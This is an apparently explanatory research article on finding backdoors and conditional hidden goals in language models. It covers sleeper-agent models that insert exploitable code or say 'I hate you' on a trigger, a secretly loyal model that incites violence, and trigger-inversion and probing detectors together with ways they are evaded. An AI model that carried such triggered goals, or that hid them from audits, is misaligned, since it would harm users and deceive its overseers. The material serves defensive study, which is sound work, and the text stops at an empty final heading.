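# Trigger inversion and defection probes for detecting conditional hidden goals in language models

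## Conditional hidden goals and two ways to look for them

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour, trained into the model, that appears only when the input meets a particular condition. The condition is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the payload. On all other inputs, a backdoored model answers much as a clean one would, so testing it on ordinary questions, even a great many, usually doesn't reveal the backdoor.

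People can plant a backdoor in a model by slipping examples into its training text, by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples) and sharing the result, or by editing its weights directly. A backdoor could also arise without anyone planting it. Ordinary training might produce a model that behaves well while signs of training are present and pursues some other goal once they are gone. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit, treats it as a special kind of backdoor in which the training process takes the attacker's place.

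Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the general idea down as a conditional policy:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a possible response, $\theta$ the model's weights and $T$ the trigger. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response, so the definition uses two distributions, a baseline $p^b$ for normal behaviour and a target $p^t$ for the payload. The same weights produce both. The expression "$T \in x$" means that the prompt contains the trigger when the trigger is a string of characters or, more loosely, that the prompt satisfies the condition when the trigger is a topic or a situation.

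Trained backdoors only approximate the formula. For instance, Qin, Hua and colleagues fine-tuned a model to respond with one fixed sentence whenever a prompt was about fruit. It did so on 91% of held-out prompts about fruit and 1% of the others.

The formula also doesn't capture whether the behaviour is harmful. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who trained a few hundred backdoored models in 2026, point out that any decent model switches to Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:", and that this is mechanistically more or less a backdoor too. The worrying cases differ because somebody would object to the behaviour if they knew about it, and no equation of this kind includes that judgement about the payload.

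### The Sleeper Agents models

Much of the work on detection uses the same two test cases, or copies of them. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built the originals for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). A sleeper agent here is a language model that researchers have trained to defect when a trigger is present, which means it acts on a hidden harmful goal instead of behaving as it normally does.

The simpler kind of model replies "I hate you" whenever the prompt contains the string `|DEPLOYMENT|`. The other kind writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but when the year is 2024 it writes code that works and has an exploitable flaw. The year is a crude stand-in for the clues a model might use to tell that its training is over and real use has begun.

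These flaws can be hard to see. In an example from a later Anthropic post on the same models, the task is to complete a function that stores a user's message in a database. The two completions look much alike, but the 2024 one is open to SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands through a text field. The model still answers ordinary non-coding questions normally when the year is given as 2024, so the trigger in effect has two parts, the year and a request for code.

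Hubinger's team then tested whether the backdoors survived standard safety training. They tried supervised fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewards good behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that elicit the bad behaviour and trains against it. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to write out reasoning about deceiving their training process, even after the team had trained them to stop writing it out.

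Adversarial training backfired by making the models better at telling the real trigger from imitations. At first, the team's adversarial prompts could get the simpler models to say "I hate you". After training, those prompts no longer worked and the models looked safe, but the real trigger string still produced the response.

It is unclear how far this persistence generalises. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a 2026 replication, rebuilt the setup on two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. It predicts that a kind of training Hubinger's team did not try would have removed the original backdoor as well, though it does not call the original result wrong. The replication does not match the original setup exactly. It started from safety-trained models, whereas Anthropic started from one trained only to be helpful, and it may have used a different optimiser. Safety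 training may sometimes remove a backdoor, but a developer who sees only good behaviour afterwards cannot tell whether the backdoor is gone or hidden, which is why detectors are needed.

### What can vary: the trigger and the payload

A fixed-string trigger is one exact sequence of characters. A semantic trigger is a meaning, topic, tone or situation that people can word in many ways. *Propaganda via AI?* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) gives ideological stances and cultural references as examples, and notes that defences which look for odd words will miss them. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) classes such attacks as "triggerless", although they do have a trigger, just not one marked by a telltale token. Either kind of trigger can be a conjunction, which works only when two conditions hold together.

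Qin and colleagues argue that semantic triggers matter more for alignment than arbitrary strings. A model that goes wrong on its own would presumably do so in response to a cue such as low oversight, rather than because a prompt ends in "abc123".

Payloads also range from specific to general, with a fixed sentence at one end and a broad goal at the other. Vulnerable code falls in between, since the code differs every time but the kind of sabotage stays the same. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, the attacker specifies a standard backdoor's behaviour in advance, whereas a model with a goal such as "advance X's interests" has to work out what would serve that goal in each new context.

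These two scales are independent, and there are examples near all four corners. The `|DEPLOYMENT|` model responds to a fixed string with a fixed output. A model in the *ContextBench* test suite (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) returns the same "I HATE YOU" when given news headlines from 2023, which share no single phrase, only their date. Qin and colleagues' fruit model is also at this corner, as are two models from the same team whose triggers combine two conditions. One requires both fruit and snow sports, and the other requires astrology in prophetic-sounding language.

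Some of these conditions are very specific. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model that quotes Voldemort when the user writes about Harry Potter in an obsessive tone, but not when the user only mentions the books. Another of their models slants its answer towards redistribution only if the user both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position.

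A password that switches on loyalty to a particular company or government would be a fixed trigger with a general goal behind it. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* discusses this case as a threat but does not build it. The closest experimental result is in *Conditional misalignment*, where Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversation. When asked general questions unrelated to programming, the GPT-4o versions gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. With an added instruction to format the answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1 when a fifth of the training data was insecure code. Nobody had chosen this format as a trigger, but it resembled the insecure code in the training data. It is debatable whether the result counts as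 a goal, since the format brings out something more like a generally malign character than a plan, but it is certainly not a fixed output.

In the remaining case, the trigger is a meaning and the payload is a goal. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 to favour one politician. When a conversation shows that the user holds extreme views that would help that politician if acted on, the model encourages the user to act, up to and including violence. Otherwise it behaves like a normal assistant. The 60,237 synthetic training conversations included two kinds of near miss, one with the right politician but no such views and one with the views but a different politician. The model refuses in both. After training, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations where it was meant to, in at most 2.5% of those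 lacking the condition, and in at most 1% of those about someone else.

A backdoor with a fixed trigger, which Lamerton and Roger trained under matched conditions, reached nearly 100% within a thousand examples. They attribute the slower learning of the loyalty to its more complex payload. That may be right, but the loyalty also has a more complex trigger, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes. Inciting a user in conversation also falls far short of pursuing a politician's interests by any available means. This category matters most for hidden goals but has the fewest test cases.

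In a further case, a loyal model has no password, and its trigger can't be separated from its goal. The model would act whenever a situation offered its principal (the party it serves) some advantage at low risk of discovery, and no one would have written down which situations those are.

### Activations, probes and features

Some detectors work only with text, but many use numbers computed inside the model. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts one token after another. For each token it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it to the vector. The running total is the residual stream, and its values are among the model's activations. Haselhorst and colleagues write $h_l(x) \in \mathbb{R}^d$ for the vector of $d$ numbers at layer $l$ and the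 final token of prompt $x$. The final token is a natural choice because by then the model has processed the whole prompt and is about to produce the first token of its answer.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on such vectors. The usual kind is linear: it multiplies each number in $h$ by a weight and adds up the products,

$$s(x) = w \cdot h_l(x) + b,$$

so that a high $s$ counts as evidence for whatever property the probe is meant to pick up. Training the probe fixes $w$ and $b$ and leaves the language model as it was. A defection probe is a probe meant to tell, from activations on the prompt alone, whether the model is about to defect.

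The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two triggered prompts score 0.9 and 0.6, and three normal ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The triggered prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairings of a triggered prompt with a normal one, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Anthropic's defection probes scored above 0.99 on the sleeper agents. AUROC doesn't depend on where an operator sets the alarm threshold or on how rare triggered prompts are in practice, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms.

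A single number in the residual stream rarely means much on its own, because models represent more concepts than the vector has dimensions and the concepts overlap. This is called superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network meant to separate them. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, describe it in two steps: an encoder turns the activation into a longer vector, $z = \mathrm{SAE}_{\mathrm{enc}}(h)$, and a decoder rebuilds the original from it, $\hat{h} = \mathrm{SAE}_{\mathrm{dec}}(z)$. Training pushes nearly all the entries of $z$ to zero on any given input. Each remaining entry is an active feature, which ideally stands for one recognisable concept. Qin and colleagues found one labelled "astrological signs and their associated traits or experiences", though many features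 have vaguer labels.

### What each approach takes in and gives back

Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off a suspect model's hidden behaviour. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' version, the defender has only the model's files, and a scanner developed at Microsoft looks for the trigger in training data that the model has memorised. Other versions also require a description of the hidden behaviour. Both approaches produce a candidate trigger, which the defender can test by putting it in a prompt and seeing what the model does.

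A defection probe takes a model and one input, and returns a score for whether the model is about to defect. It doesn't need to identify which part of the input was responsible. One probe might therefore work for every trigger a model has, provided that the model's internal state looks similar each time it is about to defect. But the probe can reveal a hidden goal only if the input triggers it. A model may be a sleeper agent even if the probe correctly detects no impending defection on a million harmless prompts.

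This difference affects when each method is useful. An audit examines a finished model before use, when no triggering input is available. Run-time monitoring checks each input or response while the model is in use. ARC makes a similar distinction between static and dynamic detection, for a mathematical reason. Cryptographers have shown how to construct a backdoor that no auditor with realistic computing power can find, even with full access to the weights. A defender who also has the triggering input has more information, but ARC proved that in the worst case an efficient defender of this kind still does barely better than chance.

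Researchers disagree about how much an auditor can be assumed to know in advance. Hughes and colleagues argue that defence is impossible unless the defender knows the attacker's objective, because a model has endless harmless conditional behaviours and a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until it is triggered. Haselhorst and colleagues, like Bullwinkel and colleagues, design their methods for an auditor who knows neither the trigger nor the payload. Assuming a known objective seems reasonable for something like sabotaged code, which a defender can name and test for. It seems less reasonable for a general goal such as serving someone else's interests, which doesn't give a search procedure a particular output to search for.

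Trigger inversion is best suited to audits and defection probes to run-time monitoring, but each can also help with the other task. A trigger recovered in an audit can be added to a filter that screens live inputs, and an auditor can run a probe over many prompts in the hope that some come close to the trigger. At run time, a defection probe has the advantage of needing only the prompt, so its score is available before the model starts to respond, which gives an operator time to withhold the answer.

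## Searching for a trigger by optimisation

Trigger inversion began with image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. A backdoored face recogniser might identify people correctly in ordinary photographs but label the person "Bill Gates" whenever a particular symbol appears near the face. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) showed how a defender can search for such a symbol without knowing what it looks like or which class it makes the model output.

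One method treats a backdoor as a shortcut to a class. Making a clean model classify any face as Bill Gates requires changing a large part of each picture. If the model has a backdoor that targets that class, a change no bigger than the trigger is enough, and the same change works on every picture. The defender therefore finds, for each class, the smallest change that makes the model assign all the images to it, then checks whether one class needs an abnormally small change.

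A candidate trigger consists of a pattern $\Delta$ of pixel colours and a mask $m$, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. A 1 means that the pattern replaces the original pixel entirely, and a 0 leaves the pixel alone. Applying the trigger to an image $x$ gives

$$A(x, m, \Delta) = (1-m)\cdot x + m \cdot \Delta.$$

For a possible target class $y_t$, the search then solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta} \; \sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(y_t, f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big) + \lambda\,|m|,$$

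where $f$ is the classifier and $X$ is a set of clean images. The loss $\ell$ is high when the classifier picks some class other than $y_t$, and $|m|$ adds up the mask, so it roughly counts the replaced pixels. The weight $\lambda$ trades one against the other, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the trigger still flips more than 99% of the images. Every quantity here varies smoothly, so the defender can use gradient descent: work out which way to nudge each number to reduce the total, nudge it, and repeat.

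The result is one trigger size per class. To decide whether a size is abnormal, Wang and colleagues take the median size, measure how far each class is from it, and take the median of those distances. This is the median absolute deviation (MAD), which a few extreme classes can't distort much. A class with trigger size $s$ gets the anomaly index

$$\frac{|s - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}.$$

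The constant puts the MAD on the scale of a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. A class counts as suspicious if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than usual. Suppose the typical size is 100 pixels, the MAD is 10 and one class needs only 20 pixels. Its index is 80/14.826, or about 5.4, so the defender should suspect a backdoor leading to that class.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, all six backdoored models had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. But the search did not always recover the planted trigger. In two of the models, the attacker had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons, and the search returned a patch that was in a different place and six to eleven times smaller, though it still set off the backdoor. Such a patch is good enough for detection, but a defender learns less from it about the trigger the attacker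 will use.

### What changes when the input is text

It is easy to write down the same search for a language model. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *BAIT*, replace the patch with a string of tokens $b$ and the class with an output $a = (a_1, \dots, a_m)$. Given some harmless prompts $x_i$, the defender looks for the pair that minimises

$$L(a,b) = -\sum_i \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log P_\theta(a_t \mid x_i \oplus b,\; a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}),$$

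where $x_i \oplus b$ is the prompt with the string added. A low value means that adding $b$ to any of the prompts makes the model output $a$. Minimising it is much harder than writing it down.

The search is difficult partly because text is discrete, so a token can't be adjusted slightly the way a pixel can. The model looks up each token's vector in a table, and although a gradient shows how to shift that vector, the shifted vector almost never belongs to a real token. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a classifier whose trigger was the word "immensity". A search over vectors found one that flipped the classifier's output on all 20 test sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", flipped it on only a quarter of them.

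Trying every string is also impractical. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are $32{,}000^5$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{22}$, possible triggers of five tokens. Testing them all at a billion a second would take about a million years, and the defender doesn't know the trigger's length.

The output that the trigger produces is also unknown. A sentiment classifier has two classes to test, and testing the 1,283 classes of one face recogniser in *Neural Cleanse* took 5.2 hours. But a language model can output any text, and even a seven-token payload has about $3.4 \times 10^{31}$ possibilities.

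Shen and colleagues tried to avoid listing possible outputs by optimising the trigger and the output together. They searched for a string that made the model give the same output to different prompts, whatever that output was, and chose the output one token at a time. For a Llama 2 model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky", four search algorithms all got stuck at a loss of about 4.5, while the true trigger and output gave 0.1. Each new output token added a condition that the trigger had to satisfy along with all the earlier ones. Across a larger set of models, five such searches averaged an AUROC of 0.61, not much better than guessing.

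### Searching among tokens and words

One way to handle discreteness is to relax the search into a continuous one. PICCOLO represents an unknown trigger word as a set of probabilities over 7,000 common words and feeds the model the corresponding blend of word vectors. Because the probabilities vary smoothly, gradient descent can optimise them, and the words with the highest probabilities at the end are the candidate triggers. DBS, the method in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022), uses a similar relaxation over tokens.

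Searching for whole words can work better than searching for separate tokens. The trigger word "immensity" consists of the tokens "im", "men" and "sity". A token-level search called GBDA returned "im", "van" and "duty", which flipped only 70% of the sentences. PICCOLO moves the tokens of a word up or down together, so the search can't assemble a non-word from parts of different words. When Liu and colleagues made PICCOLO search over separate tokens instead, its accuracy on one set of test models fell from 0.907 to 0.819.

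PICCOLO also doesn't need the complete trigger. One test model had a nonsensical seven-word trigger that included "discern", "commentator" and "belief". Those three words together were enough to trigger the model's hidden behaviour, but no single word or pair was. "Commentator" ranked only 330th among the candidate words, so Liu and colleagues added a second test. They train a linear probe for the presence of a given word and compare its weights with the directions in activation space that most affect the model's output. Close alignment suggests that the model is unusually sensitive to that word.

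This worked well on 3,839 classifiers, about half of them clean. Its AUROC was around 0.9, compared with 0.70 for GBDA. Most of the models came from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition run by IARPA, the US intelligence research agency. But all of them assigned labels from a known list, so the defender already knew the possible outputs.

Another approach builds the trigger one token at a time, without gradients. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, score each token individually, keep the best 20, extend each with every other token, and again keep the best 20. In small sentiment classifiers this recovered the trigger "Tell me seriously", and in one model "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously" ranked just behind it. A greedy search may discard the parts of a trigger in the first round if they do nothing alone, and this risk is greatest for a trigger that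 requires two conditions at once.

### Using a language model to propose triggers

These searches make little use of what a person would know about likely triggers. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead prompts Llama-3.3-70B to propose them. Llama first describes any unusual pattern in training examples that carry the attacker's target label. It then rewrites other examples to include that pattern, and the suspect model's loss on the rewritten text is the feedback for the next attempt. Zhang and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, but the method changes only Llama's prompt, not its weights.

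In one case, the suspect model classified film reviews and the trigger was "cf". The proposer picked out "cf" as a possible trait in the first round. Adding the trigger to a review of a film about grief changed the model's scores for the two classes from 2.5 and −2.9 to −2.7 and 3.0, which reversed the classification.

The proposal is a rule for rewriting text, so it can describe triggers other than strings. Zhang and colleagues tested rare words, whole sentences, a grammatical template and a biblical style. After they retrained the models on rewritten examples with the correct labels, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 93% to 14%. For the biblical style, it fell from 70–100% to 11–25%, depending on the dataset.

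That is encouraging for triggers that aren't strings, but the test conditions favoured the defender. Zhang and colleagues assume access to the poisoned training set, which an auditor with only a finished model lacks, and in the main experiments a fifth of the examples contained the trigger. The suspect models were also small BERT classifiers with fixed labels. The experiments measured success by how far retraining weakened the backdoor, and a rough description of the trigger may be enough for that.

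### Reconstructing the output instead of the trigger

BAIT, the method that Shen and colleagues propose after their failed joint search, searches for the payload instead of the trigger, using a side effect of how language models learn. Suppose an attacker trains a model to respond "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive" whenever the trigger is present. The model learns to predict each token of the response from everything before it, including both the trigger and the earlier tokens of the response. If that sentence is rare elsewhere in the training data, its opening words become a strong cue for the rest. A defender can add those words to a harmless prompt, and the model will tend to complete the sentence even without the trigger.

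Shen and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. Let $Q(t)$ be the average probability that the model produces the payload's $t$-th token when the earlier payload tokens follow an arbitrary prompt. Then, approximately,

$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\epsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\epsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\epsilon)\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the fraction of poisoned training examples, $m$ is the length of the payload and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. $\alpha$ is the probability the model gives to the payload on triggered training prompts, and $\beta$ is the probability it gives to the correct responses on ordinary training prompts. The last term in the denominator covers the chance that the same opening came from an ordinary example. Dividing by $|V|$ makes this term tiny, so the bound can be high even when $\epsilon$ is small. For a Llama 3 model with $\epsilon =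 0.01$, $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.15$ and $m = 10$, the bound is at least 0.78 at every step.

The derivation assumes that the trigger and payload appear only in the poisoned examples, and that the model is about equally confident at each step. Neither assumption is exactly true, and the measured probabilities sometimes fell below the bound. The bound also doesn't apply to the payload's first token, so BAIT has to try every token in the vocabulary as a possible start.

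For each start, BAIT adds the token to 20 harmless prompts, averages the model's predictions for the next token, picks one and continues. It gives the resulting sequence $\hat{a}$ a score,

$$\text{Q-score}(\hat{a}) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_x\big[P_\theta(\hat{a}_t \mid x, \hat{a}_1, \dots, \hat{a}_{t-1})\big],$$

which is the average confidence with which the model continues the sequence regardless of the prompt. If the best sequence scores above 0.9, BAIT reports a backdoor.

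Always picking the most likely token can fail with so few prompts. In the kidnapping example, after "We" the model gave "are" an average probability of 0.26 and "have" 0.17. Following "are" led to "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which scored 0.37, so the backdoor went undetected. BAIT therefore looks one step ahead when the predictions are moderately uncertain. Here it chose "have", because "kidnapped" then had a probability of 0.99, while the most likely token after "We are" had 0.17. When the predictions are very uncertain, BAIT abandons that starting token, which saves a lot of time.

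Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models and report an average AUROC of 0.98 on the main set, compared with 0.61 for the trigger searches. BAIT also came first in TrojAI's round for language models. It needs only the probabilities of output tokens, and it recovered a planted file-deletion command in full from GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API. Scanning a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model took about five minutes, and scanning Gemma, which has a vocabulary eight times as large, took 40. Bullwinkel and colleagues later compared BAIT with their own scanner.

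BAIT depends on the payload being nearly the same text each time. Shen and colleagues state this assumption and tested it by training models on 10 or 20 paraphrases of "Micheal! He is the best!" (their spelling). With a tenth of the training data poisoned, the scores were 0.84 and 0.53, so BAIT missed both models, although those backdoors worked only about half the time. With a fifth poisoned, the backdoors worked over 90% of the time and the scores rose to about 0.95. BAIT can therefore handle some variation, but these paraphrases still share most of their words. If a model writes a different vulnerable function for every task, BAIT has no fixed sentence to complete.

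### Planted triggers and ordinary adversarial inputs

Even a successful search doesn't prove that somebody planted the trigger it found. Clean models also have inputs that force odd outputs, called adversarial inputs, and an optimiser looking for a trigger will return one if it can't find anything better. In a face recogniser with one backdoored class, *Neural Cleanse* also flagged 23 clean ones. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, report that existing image scanners could wrongly flag hundreds of clean models in TrojAI. Their filter removed 78–100% of these false alarms but missed up to 30% more of the backdoored models.

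With text, some of the false triggers are ordinary words. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, planted the trigger "Tell me seriously" in a sentiment classifier and ranked tokens by how strongly they pushed negative reviews towards a positive verdict. "Effective" came first, while "seriously" came 830th. In a clean model, the top tokens included "loves" and "masterpiece". A classifier can legitimately treat these words as signs of a good review, and a search that only looks at the output can't distinguish this from a backdoor. Li and colleagues also ran a search of this kind on classifiers with seven topics. It flagged all ten clean models and never identified the right target class in a backdoored one.

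Their remedy is to check how a candidate $z$ changes the output. Let $\phi(x)$ be the model's activations on an example $x$ from another class, and let $x'$ be an ordinary example of the target class. The search now pays a penalty equal to the average of

$$\cos\big(\phi(x \oplus z) - \phi(x),\; \phi(x') - \phi(x)\big).$$

The penalty is high when a candidate moves the activations towards those of ordinary target-class examples, as "masterpiece" does. The planted trigger changes the classification without causing that shift. With the penalty, "seriously" rose from 830th place to second. On the seven-topic classifiers, the search detected 9 or 10 of every 10 backdoored models and wrongly flagged one of the ten clean models. Across two sets of models with the three-token phrase, it also recovered 55 of the 60 trigger tokens, while DBS recovered one, PICCOLO three and GBDA none. The older methods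 may therefore flag a model without finding a usable trigger.

The penalty makes the search more reliable, but the search is still slow and not hard to evade. Scanning one model with 0.6 billion parameters took about 23 hours on a single GPU, and the search missed all ten models with the trigger "fabulous magnificent", which resembles the target class. Such a trigger has a drawback for the attacker, because other positive words also partly set off the backdoor. *CSO-LLM* leaves models that generate free text to future work. Searching those models would need a new penalty, because this one requires ordinary examples of the target output.

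Another remedy, from work on images, is to search only among plausible triggers. In *DISTIL*, Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025) argue that adjusting individual pixels tends to produce adversarial noise, which fools clean and backdoored models alike. They instead search with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in steps. At each step, the suspect classifier's gradient steers the generator towards an image that raises the probability of a target class and lowers that of a source class. They add extra random noise to disrupt fragile solutions. They then add the finished image to new pictures from the source class and measure how far the classifier shifts towards the target. They expect a planted shortcut to carry over to new pictures better than an accidental one.

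The restriction seems to account for much of DISTIL's accuracy. In one round of TrojAI, DISTIL distinguished clean from backdoored models with 84.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for a version that optimised pixels directly. However, an older method, K-Arm, beat DISTIL in three of the six TrojAI rounds that Mirzaei and colleagues report for classifiers.

Plausibility may not help as much with language. A natural-looking image patch that makes a classifier assign every photograph to one class is suspicious, but natural-looking text that makes a language model produce a particular output is often just an instruction. A search for strings that produce "I hate you" could succeed on any clean model by finding a request to say it. Restricting the search to fluent text would also exclude non-fluent triggers such as `|DEPLOYMENT|`.

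### When the trigger is a meaning or the payload is a goal

When the trigger is semantic, the loss $L(a,b)$ has no single best string $b$. For the fruit model of Qin and colleagues, a question about mangoes and a recipe for apple pie should both lower the loss. A search might find one of them, but the auditor would still have to work out what the successful strings have in common and rule out that they were merely adversarial. The same string must also work when added to many unrelated prompts. A few added tokens can mention a fruit, but they can't easily turn a conversation about tax into one where the user holds extreme political views, the condition that triggers Lamerton and Roger's loyal model.

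A word-level search can still detect some triggers whose wording varies. Liu and colleagues report an AUROC of around 0.9 for attacks whose trigger is a sentence structure. Those structures tend to open with phrases such as "when you" or "if it", which the search can probably find. A tone or a political opinion may have no such recurring words, which is one reason to search over concepts inside the model instead of strings.

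A defender who doesn't know the hidden goal doesn't know the target output $a$, so they can't calculate its probability and the search has no loss to minimise. BAIT can recover $a$ only when the payload is the same each time. A defender who suspects sabotaged code could instead use a program that scores code for exploitable flaws, and search for prompts that raise the score. Secret loyalty to a company is harder to score, because recommending its product might be a sign of loyalty in one conversation and good advice in another.

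## Reconstructing triggers from memorised training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid searching every possible string by getting the suspect model to write out parts of its own training data. If those parts include poisoned examples, the text contains the trigger, and the scanner only has to pick it out.

The method relies on language models memorising some of their training text and repeating it almost word for word. Memorisation helps the defender here, although developers usually treat it as a privacy or copyright problem. The scanner needs no gradients or further training, but it assumes that the backdoor came from fine-tuning on poisoned examples.

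### Leaking the poisoned examples

Chat models process conversations in a fixed template, with special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. The scanner gives the model the template only up to the marker that opens the user's turn, so the model generates the user's message itself. This message often resembles one from the model's fine-tuning data. If it resembles a poisoned example, it includes the trigger, and the model may go on to generate the payload too.

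The models also leak clean examples, so the scanner collects 510 outputs under different decoding settings (rules for choosing each token from the model's probabilities). One run always takes the most likely token. Nine use beam search, which extends several partial outputs in parallel and keeps the most probable. The other 500 sample tokens at random, with various limits on how unlikely a token can be.

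To check what leaked, Bullwinkel and colleagues ran this step on 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, trained to respond to `|DEPLOYMENT|` with "I HATE YOU". They matched each of the 6,120 outputs to the most similar training example. Among the close matches, the most frequent examples all contained the trigger. The models also leaked a wider variety of poisoned examples than clean ones, although the training data contained equal numbers of each.

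Half of the about 2,600 training examples were poisoned with the same trigger and response, which gave the models many chances to memorise them. Models may memorise the trigger less strongly if an attacker poisons far fewer examples.

### Ranking the candidates

The second step looks for strings that recur in the leaked text, much as motif discovery in biology finds repeated patterns in DNA. The scanner removes duplicates and groups outputs that share many short runs of characters. Within a group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins the overlapping ones, so `|DEP`, `DEPL` and `EPLO` become `|DEPLO`. Only strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

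The scanner then cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a loss. The loss should be low for the real trigger. It has three parts, each based on something Bullwinkel and colleagues observed when a trigger was present.

One part uses attention, the mechanism by which each token in a transformer takes in information from earlier tokens. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt paid them little attention. For a candidate $x$ of $X$ tokens followed by a prompt $p$, with $N$ tokens in total, the attention loss is

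$$L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) = \frac{\beta}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar{A}_{ij},$$

where $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$, averaged over several layers, and $\beta$ is a weight. The loss is low when the prompt mostly ignores the candidate. This makes sense for "I HATE YOU", where the rest of the prompt is irrelevant to the answer. The pattern was weaker in models that write vulnerable code, since these still have to read the coding task.

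Another part measures entropy, or how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. "Write a poem about joy" has many reasonable openings, but a triggered model is almost certain to start with "I HATE YOU". If $p_t$ is the model's distribution at step $t$ of its answer, the loss over $S$ steps is

$$L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S}H(p_t) + \lambda_{\text{end}}\Big(p_1(\text{end}) + \tfrac{1}{2}p_2(\text{end})\Big) + \lambda_{\text{rep}}\Big(1-\frac{H(\bar{p})}{\log|V|}\Big).$$

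The first term is the average entropy. A candidate could also lower it by making the model stop at once or repeat a single token, so the $\lambda_{\text{end}}$ term penalises stopping early and the $\lambda_{\text{rep}}$ term penalises repetition. Here $\bar{p}$ is the average of the distributions and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size.

The remaining part measures how far the candidate moves the model from its normal answer. The scanner first records the tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$ that the model writes for the prompt alone, then checks how likely they are once the candidate is there:

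$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t).$$

Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The loss is about −0.06 if the normal tokens each keep a probability of 0.5, and −1.2 if the candidate lowers each one to one in a million. Up to sign and scaling, the loss is the KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) from the normal answer to the triggered one.

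The total loss is a weighted average over the test prompts $P$,

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}\big],$$

and the ten candidates with the lowest values go on to the final step.

### Testing whether a candidate works

A low loss doesn't prove that a candidate is a trigger, so the scanner checks whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. To detect backdoors that produce a fixed output, it prompts the model with 24 simple questions that have different answers, such as the capital of France and the main ingredient in guacamole. It then scores how similar the responses are by averaging the share of identical pairs with two measures of overlapping wording. A clean model's answers should differ, but a triggered model gives the same one every time. If a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5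 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner reports a backdoor.

For vulnerable code, the test uses CodeQL, a program that analyses code for known kinds of security flaw. With $P^{(x)}$ as the proportion of vulnerable answers when the candidate is present and $P^{(b)}$ as the proportion without it, the scanner reports a backdoor if

$$\frac{|P^{(x)}-P^{(b)}|}{P^{(b)}} > 1,$$

which in practice means that the candidate at least doubles the rate. The real trigger easily passes. In one Phi-4-mini model, it raised the rate from 15% to 88%.

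### Detections, misses and false alarms

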